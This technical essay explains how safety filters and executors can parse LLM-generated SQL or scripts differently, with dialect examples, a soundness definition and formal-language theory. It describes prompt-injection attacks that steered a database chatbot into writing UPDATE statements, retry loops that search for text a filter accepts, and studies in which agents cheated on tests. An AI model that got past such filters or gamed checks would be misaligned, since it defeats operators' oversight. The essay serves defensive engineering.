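# When the safety filter and the executor parse model-generated code differently

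## How model-written code is checked before it runs

Many applications run code written by a language model. The code may be a database query, a few shell commands or a Python script, and often no person reads it first. A model can write harmful code by mistake or because someone steered it into doing so, for instance by planting instructions in a document that the model reads. Developers therefore tend to add a program that inspects the code before it runs and either passes it on or refuses it.

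The model that writes the code is the *generator*, and the program that inspects the code is the *filter*. The *executor* is whatever finally runs the code, including anything that reads it on the way from the filter. The filter and the executor each contain a *parser*, the part of a program that turns text into a structure it can act on. The two parsers are usually different and usually written by different people. Occasionally they give the same text different meanings, which is called a *parser differential*. The executor then runs a different program from the one the filter approved.

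A company might let its sales staff question a database in plain English. The database has a table called `orders`, with a row for each order and columns for the region, date and amount. A model turns each question into SQL, the query language most such databases use. The application runs the SQL and shows the staff the resulting rows. The assistant isn't supposed to change the data, so the developers add a filter meant to allow only queries that read it.

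### One query on its way to the database

Somebody asks how much each region has sold. A good answer from the model contains this line:

```sql
SELECT region, SUM(amount) FROM orders GROUP BY region;
```

Models often wrap the code in other text, such as a code block, an explanation or JSON (a common format for structured data), and the application has to extract it. *SQL QUERY ENGINE* (Ijaz, 2026) describes an open-source system for the PostgreSQL database that tries five methods in turn. It parses the whole reply as JSON, then looks for JSON inside other text, then for a code block, then for a pattern that begins with `SELECT`, and if all of those fail, it treats the raw reply as SQL. This extraction step determines where the query starts and ends before any safety check begins.

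The filter then reads the extracted text. It may just search for certain words, or it may parse the SQL in full, but either way it returns only a yes or a no. It normally discards any structure it built while reading and passes on only the text.

In many systems the model reaches the database through an *MCP server*, a program that provides tools to the model, such as one for querying a database. *AGENTNLQ* (Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes an MCP server at the bank JPMorganChase with a tool that runs generated SQL and caps the number of rows. A developer can put the filter inside such a server or in front of it. Either way, the filter comes before the driver, the library that communicates with the database.

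The database driver may also parse the query. Psycopg, a driver often used in Python programs, lets a programmer write `%s` in a query where a value belongs. According to Psycopg's *Cursor types*, some of the driver's classes process these placeholders in Python, while others send the query to the server unchanged. SQL also uses the percent sign as a wildcard in text searches, so both the driver and the database can interpret it.

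The server again receives a string of text. PostgreSQL's *Message Flow* describes two ways of sending it. A simple query message may hold several statements separated by semicolons, and the server checks the syntax of the whole string before it runs any of it. The extended protocol allows only one statement per string, and the server returns a syntax error if there is a second. The application and its driver determine which protocol applies, so a filter cannot determine from the text alone whether a second statement would run.

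Now the engine starts again from the first character, in steps that Crunchy Data's *The Parser Stage*, a copy of a chapter of the PostgreSQL manual, lays out. A component called the lexer cuts the text into *tokens*, the smallest pieces with a meaning of their own. The sales query yields `SELECT`, `region`, a comma, `SUM`, an opening bracket and so on up to the semicolon. A *grammar*, meaning a set of rules about which tokens may stand where, then governs how they combine. The line `UPDATE orders amount = 5;` consists of perfectly good tokens and still breaks the grammar, because an `UPDATE` needs the word `SET` before the assignment. As it applies the rules, the parser builds a *syntax tree*, with one node for each part of the query:

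```
SELECT
├── columns
│   ├── region
│   └── function call: SUM
│       └── amount
├── from
│   └── orders
└── group by
    └── region
```

At this stage the tree records only that `SUM` has the form of a function call. The engine then looks up `SUM` in its catalog of tables and functions and finds that it is an aggregate, a function that works on many rows at once. A filter without access to that catalog has only the earlier tree to work from, so it must check functions by name.

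By this point, at least three components have interpreted the same text (four if the driver handled placeholders), and none has passed its interpretation to the next.

### Deciding what to let through

The crudest filter searches the text for dangerous words. SQL makes this awkward, because its key words and the names of tables and columns look alike. As Crunchy Data's *Lexical Structure* notes, one cannot tell them apart without knowing the language, and double quotes turn any word into a name. Suppose someone has unwisely called a column "update":

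```sql
SELECT "update" FROM orders;
```

This query only reads data, but a filter that searches for the word `UPDATE` rejects it. Rejecting a harmless program is called a *false rejection*. A filter that checks the syntax tree finds a `SELECT` with one column and allows the query.

With a tree in hand, the developer still has to choose what the filter does by default. A *denylist* names what to refuse and permits everything else. An *allowlist* names what to permit and refuses everything else. The difference shows on statements that nobody thought about, such as this one, which refreshes PostgreSQL's statistics about a table:

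```sql
ANALYZE orders;
```

A denylist of `INSERT`, `UPDATE` and `DELETE` lets this command through, while an allowlist that contains only `SELECT` blocks it. This command is harmless, but database engines have many statement types and new versions add more, so whoever maintains a denylist has to keep up with all of them. If an entry is missing from an allowlist, the filter rejects valid statements and users complain, so the mistake gets noticed.

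Then there is text that the filter cannot parse at all:

```sql
SELECT $$north$$;
```

PostgreSQL accepts a double dollar sign as a quotation mark, so the query `SELECT $$north$$` returns the word "north". The SQL standard doesn't include this notation, and a parser that covers only the standard stops with an error. A filter that *fails closed* then rejects the query or asks a person whether to run it. Rejecting harmless queries makes it tempting to pass unparsed ones to the database, but that sends the executor exactly the queries that the two parsers are known to handle differently.

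Failing closed is a good rule, but it works only when the filter's parser detects a problem. It doesn't catch a line that both parsers accept but interpret differently.

### Five minus minus one

Each engine has its own version of SQL, known as its *dialect*. Here is a complete query that is valid in two of them:

```sql
SELECT 5--1;
```

For the query `SELECT 5--1`, MySQL returns 6 and PostgreSQL returns 5 because they have different rules for comments, which are notes that the engine skips. In PostgreSQL, two dashes start a comment that runs to the end of the line. PostgreSQL removes comments before it analyses the syntax, so only `SELECT 5` remains. According to MySQL's *'--' as the Start of a Comment*, two dashes start a comment in MySQL only if whitespace follows them. Here a digit follows, so MySQL treats both dashes as minus signs and calculates 5 - (-1) = 6.

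```
MySQL                     PostgreSQL

SELECT                    SELECT
└── subtract              └── 5
    ├── 5
    └── negate
        └── 1
```

MySQL's developers deliberately departed from the SQL standard, in which two dashes always open a comment, because of problems with code that programs generate. The manual's example is an application that charges an account by inserting a number into `balance=balance-charge`. When the charge is a credit of one, the number is −1 and the application produces `balance--1`. If the two dashes opened a comment, the engine would discard the rest of the line and set the balance to itself, leaving it unchanged without raising an error. The condition that selects the account would still apply, but only because the manual's example puts it on the next line.

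Oracle's *MySQL 9.5 Reference Manual Including MySQL NDB Cluster 9.5* still includes the rule, and either a space or a control character after the dashes satisfies it. A filter that reimplements the rule has to accept both.

A mismatch between how the filter and the database parse a query can cause harm in either direction. If the filter follows PostgreSQL's rule for comments and the database is MySQL, the filter discards as a comment some text that the database will run, and so never inspects it. If the filter follows MySQL's rule and the database is PostgreSQL, the filter inspects text that the database will ignore, which is harmful when the filter approves a query because of a condition in that text.

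Tools from the same vendor can parse the same code differently. In *Bug #25957 Invalid Single Line Comment syntax recognized in \. command*, a user reported that the MySQL command-line client treats a line that starts with two dashes as a comment even when no space follows, while MySQL's Query Browser rejects the same line. MySQL's staff confirmed the report in 2007, but in 2009 Jim Winstead declined to change the client's default because too much had come to rely on it. A filter that matches the MySQL server exactly would therefore still differ from an executor that feeds scripts through that client.

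### Three published designs

Published systems that run generated code check it in different ways, and some depend on a second parser more than others.

Bogdanov and colleagues use a denylist. Their system answers business questions by writing SQL, with several cooperating model-driven components, and it has the same aim as the sales assistant: the agents should never modify the database. Its guardrails stop nine kinds of statement from executing, namely insert, update, delete, merge, create, alter, drop, truncate and replace. The paper does not specify whether the guardrails look for these words in the text or for such statements in a syntax tree, and for a person auditing the system that is the first thing to find out. `REPLACE`, for one, is a statement in MySQL and also an ordinary text function:

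```sql
SELECT REPLACE(region, 'N', 'North') FROM orders;
```

A word search would refuse this harmless query, but a check on the statement type would allow it. The system runs its queries through SQLGlot, an open-source SQL parser, but the paper describes this step as a way to give the model feedback on syntax so that it can correct its mistakes. The system could evidently have used SQLGlot's parse tree to check the statement type as well, though the database would still build its own tree, which might differ.

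*Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (Luo, Piet and Wagner, 2026) describes Sieve, a system built at Berkeley that writes Python or Bash scripts to search log files and scans each script for prohibited patterns before running it. For Python, the scan walks the syntax tree and rejects certain imports and calls, any operation that writes files, and any script that does not refer to the log file it received. For Bash, the scan only goes through the tokens, looking for destructive commands, such as file deletion, and for redirection, which can send output into a file. Scripts that pass run in a sandbox, where they have no outbound network access and cannot write files outside their working directory.

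Luo and colleagues also measured how often such a scan rejects scripts. Their 133 test questions all ask for information from logs, so a model that followed its instructions perfectly would never fail the check. When a script does fail, the system returns the rejection message to the model and allows up to four retries. With retries switched off, safety rejections occurred on 23% of the questions on average, and on half of the complex questions about Linux audit logs. Some of the rejected scripts may really have tried to write files, but the paper does not separate these from false rejections. Those figures are for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A separate run with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced no safety rejections. The rejection rate therefore depends on the generator as well as the filter, and a developer who changes models should measure it again.

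Retries rescue most of the rejected scripts, but they also give the filter more chances to make a mistake. The model is given the reason for each rejection and rewrites its code until the filter accepts it, so the filter may have to check several versions of a program. Misreading one version is enough to let through code that breaks the policy. Luo and colleagues do not claim that Sieve is sound, meaning that it never accepts a program that breaks the policy. They describe its output check and sandbox as "defense-in-depth measures, not guarantees".

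Ijaz's main protection against writes is a read-only database connection, not inspection of the SQL. The application has the driver make the connection read-only as soon as it connects, so the database rejects any `INSERT` or `DROP` the model then writes. Limits of this kind, which the database or operating system applies while the code runs, are *engine-level enforcement*. Their large advantage here is that the engine applies them using its own parse of the query, so there is no second parse to disagree with. If the five-method extraction cuts a query in the wrong place, the likely result is a failed answer.

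Ijaz calls the read-only setting "a hard boundary". That seems too strong, because the setting belongs to the same session in which the model's SQL runs. A database account without write permission is a stronger safeguard. The read-only setting also doesn't limit what the SQL can read. If the sales database also held a table of salaries, the connection would allow a `SELECT` on that table because the query would change nothing.

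## Stating what the filter guarantees, and against which generator

Bogdanov and colleagues want agents that never modify the database, and Luo and colleagues want scripts that never write files. Each of these is a *policy*, a statement of what the code may do when it runs. A policy is about a running program, though, and a filter sees only text. A developer who wants to rely on the filter needs a claim that connects the two. That claim is *soundness*, and in full it goes like this:

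> For every text *s*, if the filter accepts *s*, then running *s* on this executor, in its present state, stays within the policy.

"Every text" includes text that no model has yet produced and no programmer would think of writing. "This executor" means one particular database or interpreter, in one version, with its driver. "Its present state" means the settings, tables and functions that exist when the code runs. So a filter can be sound only for a given executor, and a database upgrade can make it unsound even if the filter hasn't changed.

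The developers of the sales assistant might write their guarantee like this:

> Whatever text the filter accepts, running it on PostgreSQL 18 through Psycopg, under the account `sales_reader` and with the settings in our deployment file, changes no stored data and reads no table except `orders`.

An auditor can test that sentence phrase by phrase and see what the developers left out. For example, the policy allows queries that tie up the server for an hour or return ten million rows. If either matters, the policy needs another clause.

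The definition restricts only what the filter accepts, so a filter that rejects everything is sound but useless. A filter that accepts everything has no false rejections but provides no protection. Soundness and the false-rejection rate are separate properties, and doing well on one is no evidence of doing well on the other. A lower rejection rate would have made Luo and colleagues' system more pleasant to use but no safer. Accuracy is an even worse way to describe a filter because it combines the two properties. On a test set of 990 harmless programs and 10 harmful ones, a filter that accepts everything is 99% accurate.

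For most useful policies on a language as rich as Python, computability theory rules out a filter that is both sound and free of false rejections. The developer has to give up one of these properties, and accepting false rejections does less harm than giving up soundness.

Shrinking the set of texts also makes soundness easier. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the action-selector pattern, in which the model only picks from a list of predefined actions, such as a fixed SQL query with placeholders for a few values. A person can read every query on the list before the system goes live. But the sales staff would lose most of what they wanted, because they could ask only questions that somebody had foreseen.

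### Five conditions

To judge a text, the filter has to predict what the executor will do with it. The prediction is reliable if five conditions hold:

1. The filter and the executor read the text alike.
2. The filter examines every part of the syntax tree.
3. The filter knows what each part does.
4. The filter knows the settings and session state under which the text will run.
5. The text that runs is the text that the filter checked.

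If all five conditions hold, the filter has the right program, has examined every part of it and has identified each part's effects, so it only has to compare those effects with the policy. Each condition can fail while the other four hold.

Quotation marks are enough to break condition one:

```sql
SELECT "region" FROM orders;
```

For the query `SELECT "region" FROM orders`, PostgreSQL returns the region of every order. MySQL, with its default settings, reads `"region"` as a string and returns the word "region" once per order. A filter that applies PostgreSQL's rules in front of a MySQL server will therefore record that the query read a column when it read none. *Dial* (2026), which describes a system for writing SQL in a chosen dialect, lists many such differences. Some databases join two strings with a function, others with `||` or `+`, and the syntax for limiting the number of rows also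 varies. Often the wrong form produces an error. MySQL, for instance, rejects a query that uses an unnamed subquery in place of a table. The more worrying cases are those like `"region"`, where both parsers accept the text but interpret it differently.

Condition two fails when the filter has the right tree and doesn't walk all of it. Suppose the policy lets the assistant read only `orders`, and the filter checks the tables in the main `FROM` clause:

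```sql
SELECT region FROM orders
WHERE amount > (SELECT AVG(amount) FROM targets);
```

The main clause references only `orders`. The inner query reads a second table, `targets`, which is harmless here but still outside the policy.

For condition three, consider a query that is short enough for any filter to examine completely:

```sql
SELECT nextval('invoice_number');
```

This `SELECT` calls one function, `nextval`, which in PostgreSQL returns the next number from a stored counter and advances it for everybody. A filter that treats every `SELECT` as read-only will approve the query, and the company's invoices will skip a number.

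Condition four concerns things that do not appear in the text. PostgreSQL groups tables into *schemas*, and each session has a search path, a list of schemas in which the server looks for a table name. If something earlier in the session put an archive schema at the front of that list, `SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders` adds up last year's orders. The filter parses the query correctly but is wrong about which table it reads. Some settings also change the parse. MySQL has a mode in which double quotes mark names, as they do in PostgreSQL, so a filter that follows MySQL's default rules misreads `"region"` once an administrator switches that mode on. Such a case could go under condition one or four, and it belongs under four if the filter would have been right had it been given the setting.

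Condition five often fails through helpfulness. An application might add a row limit to each query after the filter has approved it:

```sql
SELECT region FROM orders; LIMIT 100
```

The model had ended its query with a semicolon, so the limit became a second, meaningless statement. The server refused the string, the user saw an error and no harm was done. But the server had received a different string from the one the filter approved.

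Ijaz's system generates a SQL query in one stage and runs it in a second. If the query fails, the model rewrites it during the second stage and the system runs the new version. The system has no SQL filter, and a developer might naturally add one between the two stages. That filter would check the first query but none of the rewrites. To check every query, the filter has to run inside the loop, immediately before each execution.

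The five conditions are sufficient for soundness but not strictly necessary. A filter that rejects everything is sound, yet it meets none of them. It is enough for the conditions to hold for the texts that the filter accepts. A developer who is unsure how a database treats double quotes can have the filter reject every query that contains one, although this will also reject some safe queries. Allowlists suit the job well because a filter that permits only a small, plain subset of SQL needs to match the database's interpretation only on that subset.

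### Two generators

A developer can worry about two kinds of model. An *adversarial generator* is a model whose output an attacker is steering toward harm. The attacker may be the user or someone who planted text in the data the model reads. An *inventive generator* writes unusual code without an attacker's involvement, because it samples widely or keeps trying after refusals.

The definition of soundness does not depend on who wrote the text, so a sound filter's guarantee holds whichever generator produced it. But a measured error rate is an average over the programs in the test, so it can change with the model, as Luo and colleagues' rejection rate did, or with the prompts and questions.

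Nobody seems to have directly measured how often an inventive generator writes code that two parsers interpret differently. Research on *text-to-SQL*, the task of turning a question into a query, gives indirect evidence by showing how inconsistently models perform across SQL dialects.

*UniQL* (Gao, Tao et al., 2026) pairs 1,534 questions with a correct query in each of 16 dialects, over the same data. Each model was given the database's structure and told which dialect to use, and its query's results were compared with those of the correct query. The best model tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, was right 54.6% of the time on average, with scores from 37.7% to 63.8% depending on the dialect. Models have improved a good deal since then. The low average reflects hard questions as much as dialect trouble, since the same model scored only about 60% in SQLite, the dialect in which the questions originated.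 The spread between dialects is therefore better evidence of dialect trouble than the average is.

*PolySQL* (Perlitz, Venezian and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 300 questions in each of six SQL dialects, for a total of 28,800 runs. Accuracy was on average 10.1% lower in the other five dialects than in SQLite, even though the prompts included a short list of syntax rules for each dialect. When a model answered correctly in SQLite but wrongly in another dialect, it had written valid SQL with altered logic in 61% of cases and invalid syntax in only 8%. A developer who relies on database errors to catch dialect mistakes will therefore miss most of them.

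The two studies support the claim that models don't keep SQL dialects cleanly apart, so it would be unwise to assume that a model working with PostgreSQL writes only the core SQL that dialects share. Neither study measures parser differentials, however. When a model writes the wrong logic for Snowflake, every parser may still parse the query the same way.

Perlitz and colleagues also tried SQLGlot, the parser in Bogdanov and colleagues' system, as a translator between dialects. Only 41% of the reference queries ran after SQLGlot translated them into the target dialect, and only 46% of the models' queries ran after translation back into SQLite. These results count against having the filter translate each query into a dialect it handles well before checking it. More fundamentally, if the filter checks the translation but the database runs the original, the design itself violates condition five.

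### One in a million

Suppose that a developer does have an estimate, and that a fraction *p* of the programs a model writes fall where the two parsers disagree. One program avoids all such places with probability 1 − *p*. If the programs are independent, then *n* of them all avoid these places with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance that at least one does not is

> 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For *p* equal to one in a million, the chance grows as follows:

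| Programs run | Chance of at least one disagreement |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

A service that runs 10,000 queries a day gets through its first million in 100 days. By then, a disagreement that sounded negligible has more likely than not occurred. (When *p* is small, the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−*np*), so what counts is the product of *n* and *p*.)

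This may still be tolerable when no attacker is involved. Most disagreements, like the two readings of `SELECT 5--1`, would not break the policy. A developer could reasonably accept the risk after looking at such a table and considering how much harm a violation could do, provided that the estimate of *p* comes from enough test programs.

The calculation treats each program as a draw from the model's ordinary output, with *p* as the frequency of bad draws. It no longer holds once somebody can plant text in the model's input. An attacker who knows of one text on which the parsers disagree will try to make the model write it. The relevant probability is then how often that attempt succeeds, however rare the text is in ordinary use.

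Attempts to steer the SQL a model writes often succeed. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023). They built a job-listings site with a chatbot that answered questions by writing SQL. The chatbot used LangChain, a popular library for connecting models to other software, and its database account could run any statement on any table. They wrote seven attacks, which included deleting tables and reading other users' records, and ran each 30 times against OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Every attack succeeded in every run, except one that worked in only 60% of runs on one of the two chatbot designs.

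Two of the seven attacks matter most to a filter's author because the attacker never spoke to the chatbot. The attacker put instructions in the description field of a job posting, and the model read them when another user asked an ordinary question about job descriptions. In one of the attacks, the model then wrote an `UPDATE` that changed a third person's email address. Pedro and colleagues had also tried to protect the database with rules in the prompt, such as an instruction to perform only `SELECT` operations, and found ways past them. They knew of no way to write a prompt that is provably secure against all inputs.

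When they repeated the attacks on six other models, nearly all the attacks worked on the models reliable enough to run the chatbot. Those models date from 2023. Newer ones are harder to steer, but attacks on them can still succeed. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) measured the average number of queries before planted instructions succeeded against agents that query databases. With OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, the averages were between 4 and 9 across two versions of the attack and three database sizes, and database size made no consistent difference. With OpenAI's o4-mini, only one category of attack succeeded.

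An average of 9 queries corresponds to a success rate of roughly one in nine per query. With that rate as *p*, the chance of at least one success passes 90% after 20 queries. The figure shows how strongly planted text can influence what the model writes, but it doesn't estimate how often an attacker would get past a particular filter, because these attacks aimed to leak data and didn't need a parser differential.

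More recent models do better, but their failure rates are still far above one in a million. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), a public record of safety tests, includes a November 2026 contest in which people tried to break the safeguards of 24 models. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the most resistant model and 11.4% of the time against the least resistant. The contest was not about SQL, but 0.3% is 3,000 times one in a million, and an attacker can make many attempts.

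*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) surveys several kinds of attack on web applications. It concludes that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to a component that trusts whatever the model sends, such as a database, rather than creating the weakness itself. In the paper's experiment, on a different kind of attack, seven models varied widely in how susceptible they were. Switching to a better model therefore changes the odds that an attack succeeds but doesn't remove the weakness.

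Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that tools that try to recognize malicious prompts or replies "raise the bar" for attackers but guarantee nothing. They hold that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. A sound code filter is one way to meet that standard for the actions its policy covers, but a low error rate is not enough.

### Retries as a search

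An inventive generator can resemble an adversarial one without anyone intending it, usually because of a retry loop. In Luo and colleagues' system, for example, the model rewrites a refused program and resubmits it.

Developers have good reasons to build such loops. Ijaz's version, which responds to database errors and not to a filter, raised the best model's accuracy by 9.3 percentage points, to 57.3%, on a test of 75 questions. Repair works because the feedback is precise: the model gets the full error message, including any column name PostgreSQL suggests as a correction.

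When the feedback comes from a filter, the same mechanism becomes a search for text that the filter accepts. Say that on each attempt the model writes a harmless program that the filter accepts with probability *h*, and a program that breaks the policy but slips past the filter with probability *m*. The filter refuses everything else and sends it back. The loop stops at the first accepted program, and the share of accepted programs that break the policy is

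> *m* / (*m* + *h*)

With *m* at one in a million and *h* at 90%, the share of accepted programs that break the policy is about one in a million. If the obvious solution to a request is forbidden and a permitted one is hard to find, *h* might drop to 1%, and with the same filter about one accepted program in 10,000 breaks the policy. If no permitted program can do what the user asked, and the model never gives up, *h* is zero and every program that gets through has been wrongly accepted. A cap on retries reduces the number of such programs but doesn't change their share.

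This assumes that *m* stays the same between attempts, which is optimistic. When a refusal identifies the forbidden feature, the model tends to replace that feature and keep the rest of its plan. Its next attempt does the same job in a less common way, which is the kind a filter's author is most likely to have overlooked.

The test for success can have the same effect. Ijaz's loop stops only when a query runs without error and returns at least one row, so it treats an empty result as a failure even when that result is correct. If the policy confines each salesperson to one region and a query for that region finds nothing, such a loop asks the model for a different query. Ijaz gives "an overly restrictive filter", meaning a condition in the query, as an example of what a second attempt can repair. The loop can also revise the user's question and use the revised version in later attempts.

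A simple precaution is to treat coding errors and policy refusals differently. If the model misspells a column name, the system can return all the error detail the database offers. If the filter refuses a script on policy grounds, the system can end the attempt, or refer it to a person after one retry. Luo and colleagues observed that retries helped accuracy most when the model received a detailed error trace and less when it received a generic safety refusal, so giving up retries after refusals should reduce accuracy less. Accuracy would still suffer where a filter refuses as many scripts as theirs did with Gemini, and in that case it is better to reduce the false rejections first.

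### Whether a well-meaning model needs a sound filter

Many developers will object that this doesn't describe their situation. Their users are colleagues, and their model comes from a reputable company and tries to help. They want the filter to catch occasional slips, as a spelling checker does, and nobody asks for proof that a spelling checker catches everything. They will also point out that every false rejection annoys someone immediately.

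This argument has some merit, but it assumes that a benign model will write benign code, which isn't guaranteed if strangers can add text to its prompt. The users of Luo and colleagues' system are security analysts, a highly trusted group. The system can include sample lines from a log in the prompt to show the model the log's format. One of the logs records attempts to sign in to a server remotely, and such logs commonly contain the user names that people tried. Anyone who can reach the server can type a user name, so an outsider can write a few words of the prompt even when all the system's users are trusted. Luo and colleagues do not report an attack of this kind.

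A model that means well toward its user may also still try to cheat the check. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before seeing any teammate's work, 33% of them cheated to pass without being asked to. Rejection did little to discourage cheating, and 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the same cheat in the shared record. Cheating on a task is different from evading a safety filter, and a model might well be more willing to accept a refusal on safety grounds. But a filter inside a retry loop is also an automated check that can keep the model from finishing its task. Cheating rates also vary widely by model. In Gray Swan's tests, the share of runs in which an agent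 cheated ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the second figure as given in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Vaid's results also bear on applications that store successful queries and show them to the model as examples. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had seen a cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had previously seen an empty record. By analogy, a program that slipped past the filter once could become the pattern for many more if the application saves it as a good example. Developers who keep such a store should be able to remove entries when someone finds a mistake in the filter.

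The objection does hold in a narrower setting, where everything the model reads comes from trusted people, a policy refusal ends the attempt, and a database account without write permission would stop the worst outcomes anyway. There, an unsound filter with a measured error rate is a sensible convenience, because it catches slips early and its messages can be clearer than a database error. The developers should describe it that way, for instance by writing, "The filter missed no violations in 50,000 test queries from our current model. The account's permissions are what prevent writes." Anyone who later connects the assistant to customer emails, or swaps the model, can then see which protection they still have.

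## Choosing a parser: what formal language theory allows

Whether the filter and the executor parse a text the same way depends mostly on the parser that the developer puts in the filter. Researchers in *language-theoretic security*, or LangSec, have worked on this kind of problem since around 2010. They treat the inputs that a program accepts as a *formal language*, which is a set of strings. The developer should define that set, usually with a grammar, before writing any code that acts on the input.

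LangSec's mission statement, *Recognition, Validation, and Compositional Correctness for Real World Security*, calls for every program to pass its input through a recognizer before using it. The recognizer reads the whole input, rejects anything outside the expected language and turns the rest into structured data. The program then works only from that data. The paper also requires components that exchange messages to parse them equivalently. Most code filters follow only part of this advice, because they read the whole query first but then pass the raw text to the database.

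### Intrusion detectors in 1998

The problem is older than LangSec. An *intrusion detection system* copies network traffic and searches it for signs of an attack. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, pointed out that such a system has to predict what the receiving computer will do with each packet of data, and often can't. Most operating systems discard a packet with a wrong checksum, but some older ones may accept it. A computer that has run out of memory discards packets it would normally accept, and the detection system can't easily tell when this happens. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular products and found all of them vulnerable to each of their attacks.

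They called it *insertion* when the monitor accepts data that the receiver rejects, and *evasion* when the receiver accepts data that the monitor misses. `SELECT 5--1` leads to insertion when only the filter follows MySQL's comment rule, and to evasion when only the database does. Those monitors only watched copies of the traffic, so they could not stop it when they crashed. Code has to pass through a code filter before it runs, so the filter can block it.

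*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) calls adding a monitor to a weak system "hardly an improvement in the long run", because the monitor has to reproduce the way that system processes its input, and it may be impossible to prove that the two computations match. This is a strong argument against a monitor that must cover everything its target accepts. A filter, however, can refuse any text its author is unsure about. How much it must refuse depends on what the author can establish about the two parsers.

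### Classes of language

Language theory sorts languages by the kind of memory a program needs to recognize them. A *regular* language needs only a fixed amount, however long the text is. A list of columns is an example:

```
list → column | column , list
```

The arrow means "may consist of" and the bar means "or". A program reading such a list only has to track whether a column or a comma should come next. Textbook regular expressions describe exactly the regular languages.

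Queries inside queries need more memory:

```
source → orders | ( SELECT region FROM source )
```

This rule contains itself, with text on both sides, so a query can open any number of parentheses and must close them all. A program with a fixed amount of memory can't keep count of the open parentheses once there are too many. Rules like this one form a *context-free* grammar, and a program that follows them needs a stack, a list from which it can remove only the most recently added item.

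In the `source` rule, the next token always settles which alternative applies, because one begins with a word and the other with a parenthesis. A context-free language is *deterministic* if a program with a stack can read it from left to right without ever guessing. Other context-free languages don't allow this:

```
mirror → a mirror a | b mirror b | nothing
```

The `mirror` rule produces even-length palindromes. A program reading one from left to right has to guess where the middle is.

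A question about languages is *decidable* if some program always stops with the right answer. Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith, in *Seventy Years of Parsing*, list which questions about two grammars are decidable:

| Question | Regular | Deterministic context-free | Context-free in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they accept the same strings? | Decidable | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Do they build the same trees? | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable |

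Whether two deterministic pushdown automata accept the same language was an open problem until Géraud Sénizergues proved it decidable in the late 1990s. *A Short Decidability Proof for DPDA Language Equivalence via First-Order Grammars* (Jančar, 2010) gives a shorter proof. Deciding equivalence can still take too long. According to *Equivalence of pushdown automata via first-order grammars* (2018), the best known upper bound on the problem's complexity grows faster than any fixed-height tower of exponentials. Faster methods exist for some narrower classes of grammar.

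### The same strings or the same trees

Two parsers can accept exactly the same strings and still disagree about what they mean. Here are two grammars for subtraction:

```
Grammar A:  diff → diff - number | number
Grammar B:  diff → number - diff | number
```

Grammars A and B both accept `5-3-1`, but A groups it as (5-3)-1, which is 1, and B groups it as 5-(3-1), which is 3. A test that compares only which strings the grammars accept would pass this pair, even though they build different trees for every accepted string with two or more minus signs.

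A filter therefore needs to build the same trees as the executor, a property called *structural equivalence*. Ali and Smith point out in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* that structural equivalence is decidable even for context-free grammars, a result from 1968 that the standard textbook account leaves out. Structural equivalence is stricter than accepting the same strings, but it is easier to decide because the tree can be written into the text. To do this, we choose two bracket symbols that occur nowhere else and replace every rule A → w with A → [w]. Grammar A then produces `[[[5]-3]-1]` for `5-3-1`, and grammar B produces `[5-[3-[1]]]`. Two grammars build the same trees exactly when their bracketed versions accept the same strings. This can be decided because the brackets mark where each part begins and ends, which makes bracketed languages deterministic.

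The brackets record the shape of a tree but not the names of its nodes. Two grammars can therefore produce the same brackets even when one treats `"region"` as a column and the other treats it as a string. Using a different pair of brackets for each kind of node would expose the difference, if both grammars use the same kinds.

A filter also doesn't need equivalence, because its trees have to agree with the database's only for the texts it accepts. For plain strings, the corresponding question is *containment*, whether every string in one language is also in another. *A Note on Limited Pushdown Alphabets in Stateless Deterministic Pushdown Automata* (2012) notes that containment is undecidable even for a very restricted class of deterministic languages.

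Brackets also help here because bracketed languages are *visibly pushdown languages*, in which each symbol determines what happens to the stack. Containment is decidable for them, and *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) uses this to check the shape of messages between AI agents. So if a developer had one grammar for the filter and an unambiguous one for the database, a program could in principle check that every tree in the first also occurs in the second.

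### Why this doesn't certify a real parser

It is hard to get a grammar that covers everything the database does with a text. Sassaman and colleagues report that PostgreSQL, MySQL and SQLite all use deterministic context-free grammars. But those grammars describe sequences of tokens, after the lexer has dealt with comments and quotation marks. The two readings of `SELECT 5--1` come from the lexers, so MySQL and PostgreSQL could share one grammar and still return different results. The disagreement over `"region"` also starts in the lexer.

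Adding the lexer's rules to the grammar can make the language no longer context-free. PostgreSQL allows a tag between the dollar signs of a quoted string, as in `$a$north$a$`, and the closing tag must match the opening one. No context-free grammar can require one part of a text to repeat another, however long that part is. Lucas and colleagues use a doubled string as their example of a language that is not context-free. Shell scripts have the same feature in here-documents, which are blocks of text that end at a word defined in the script.

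A lot of parsing code doesn't follow a grammar. Ali and Smith found a parser that ran the search program `grep` to look for a keyword in its input. Even *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019), which defines mathematically what shell scripts do, uses the parser from the C code of dash, the default `/bin/sh` on Debian and Ubuntu. That parser lacks some common extensions and mishandles characters longer than one byte.

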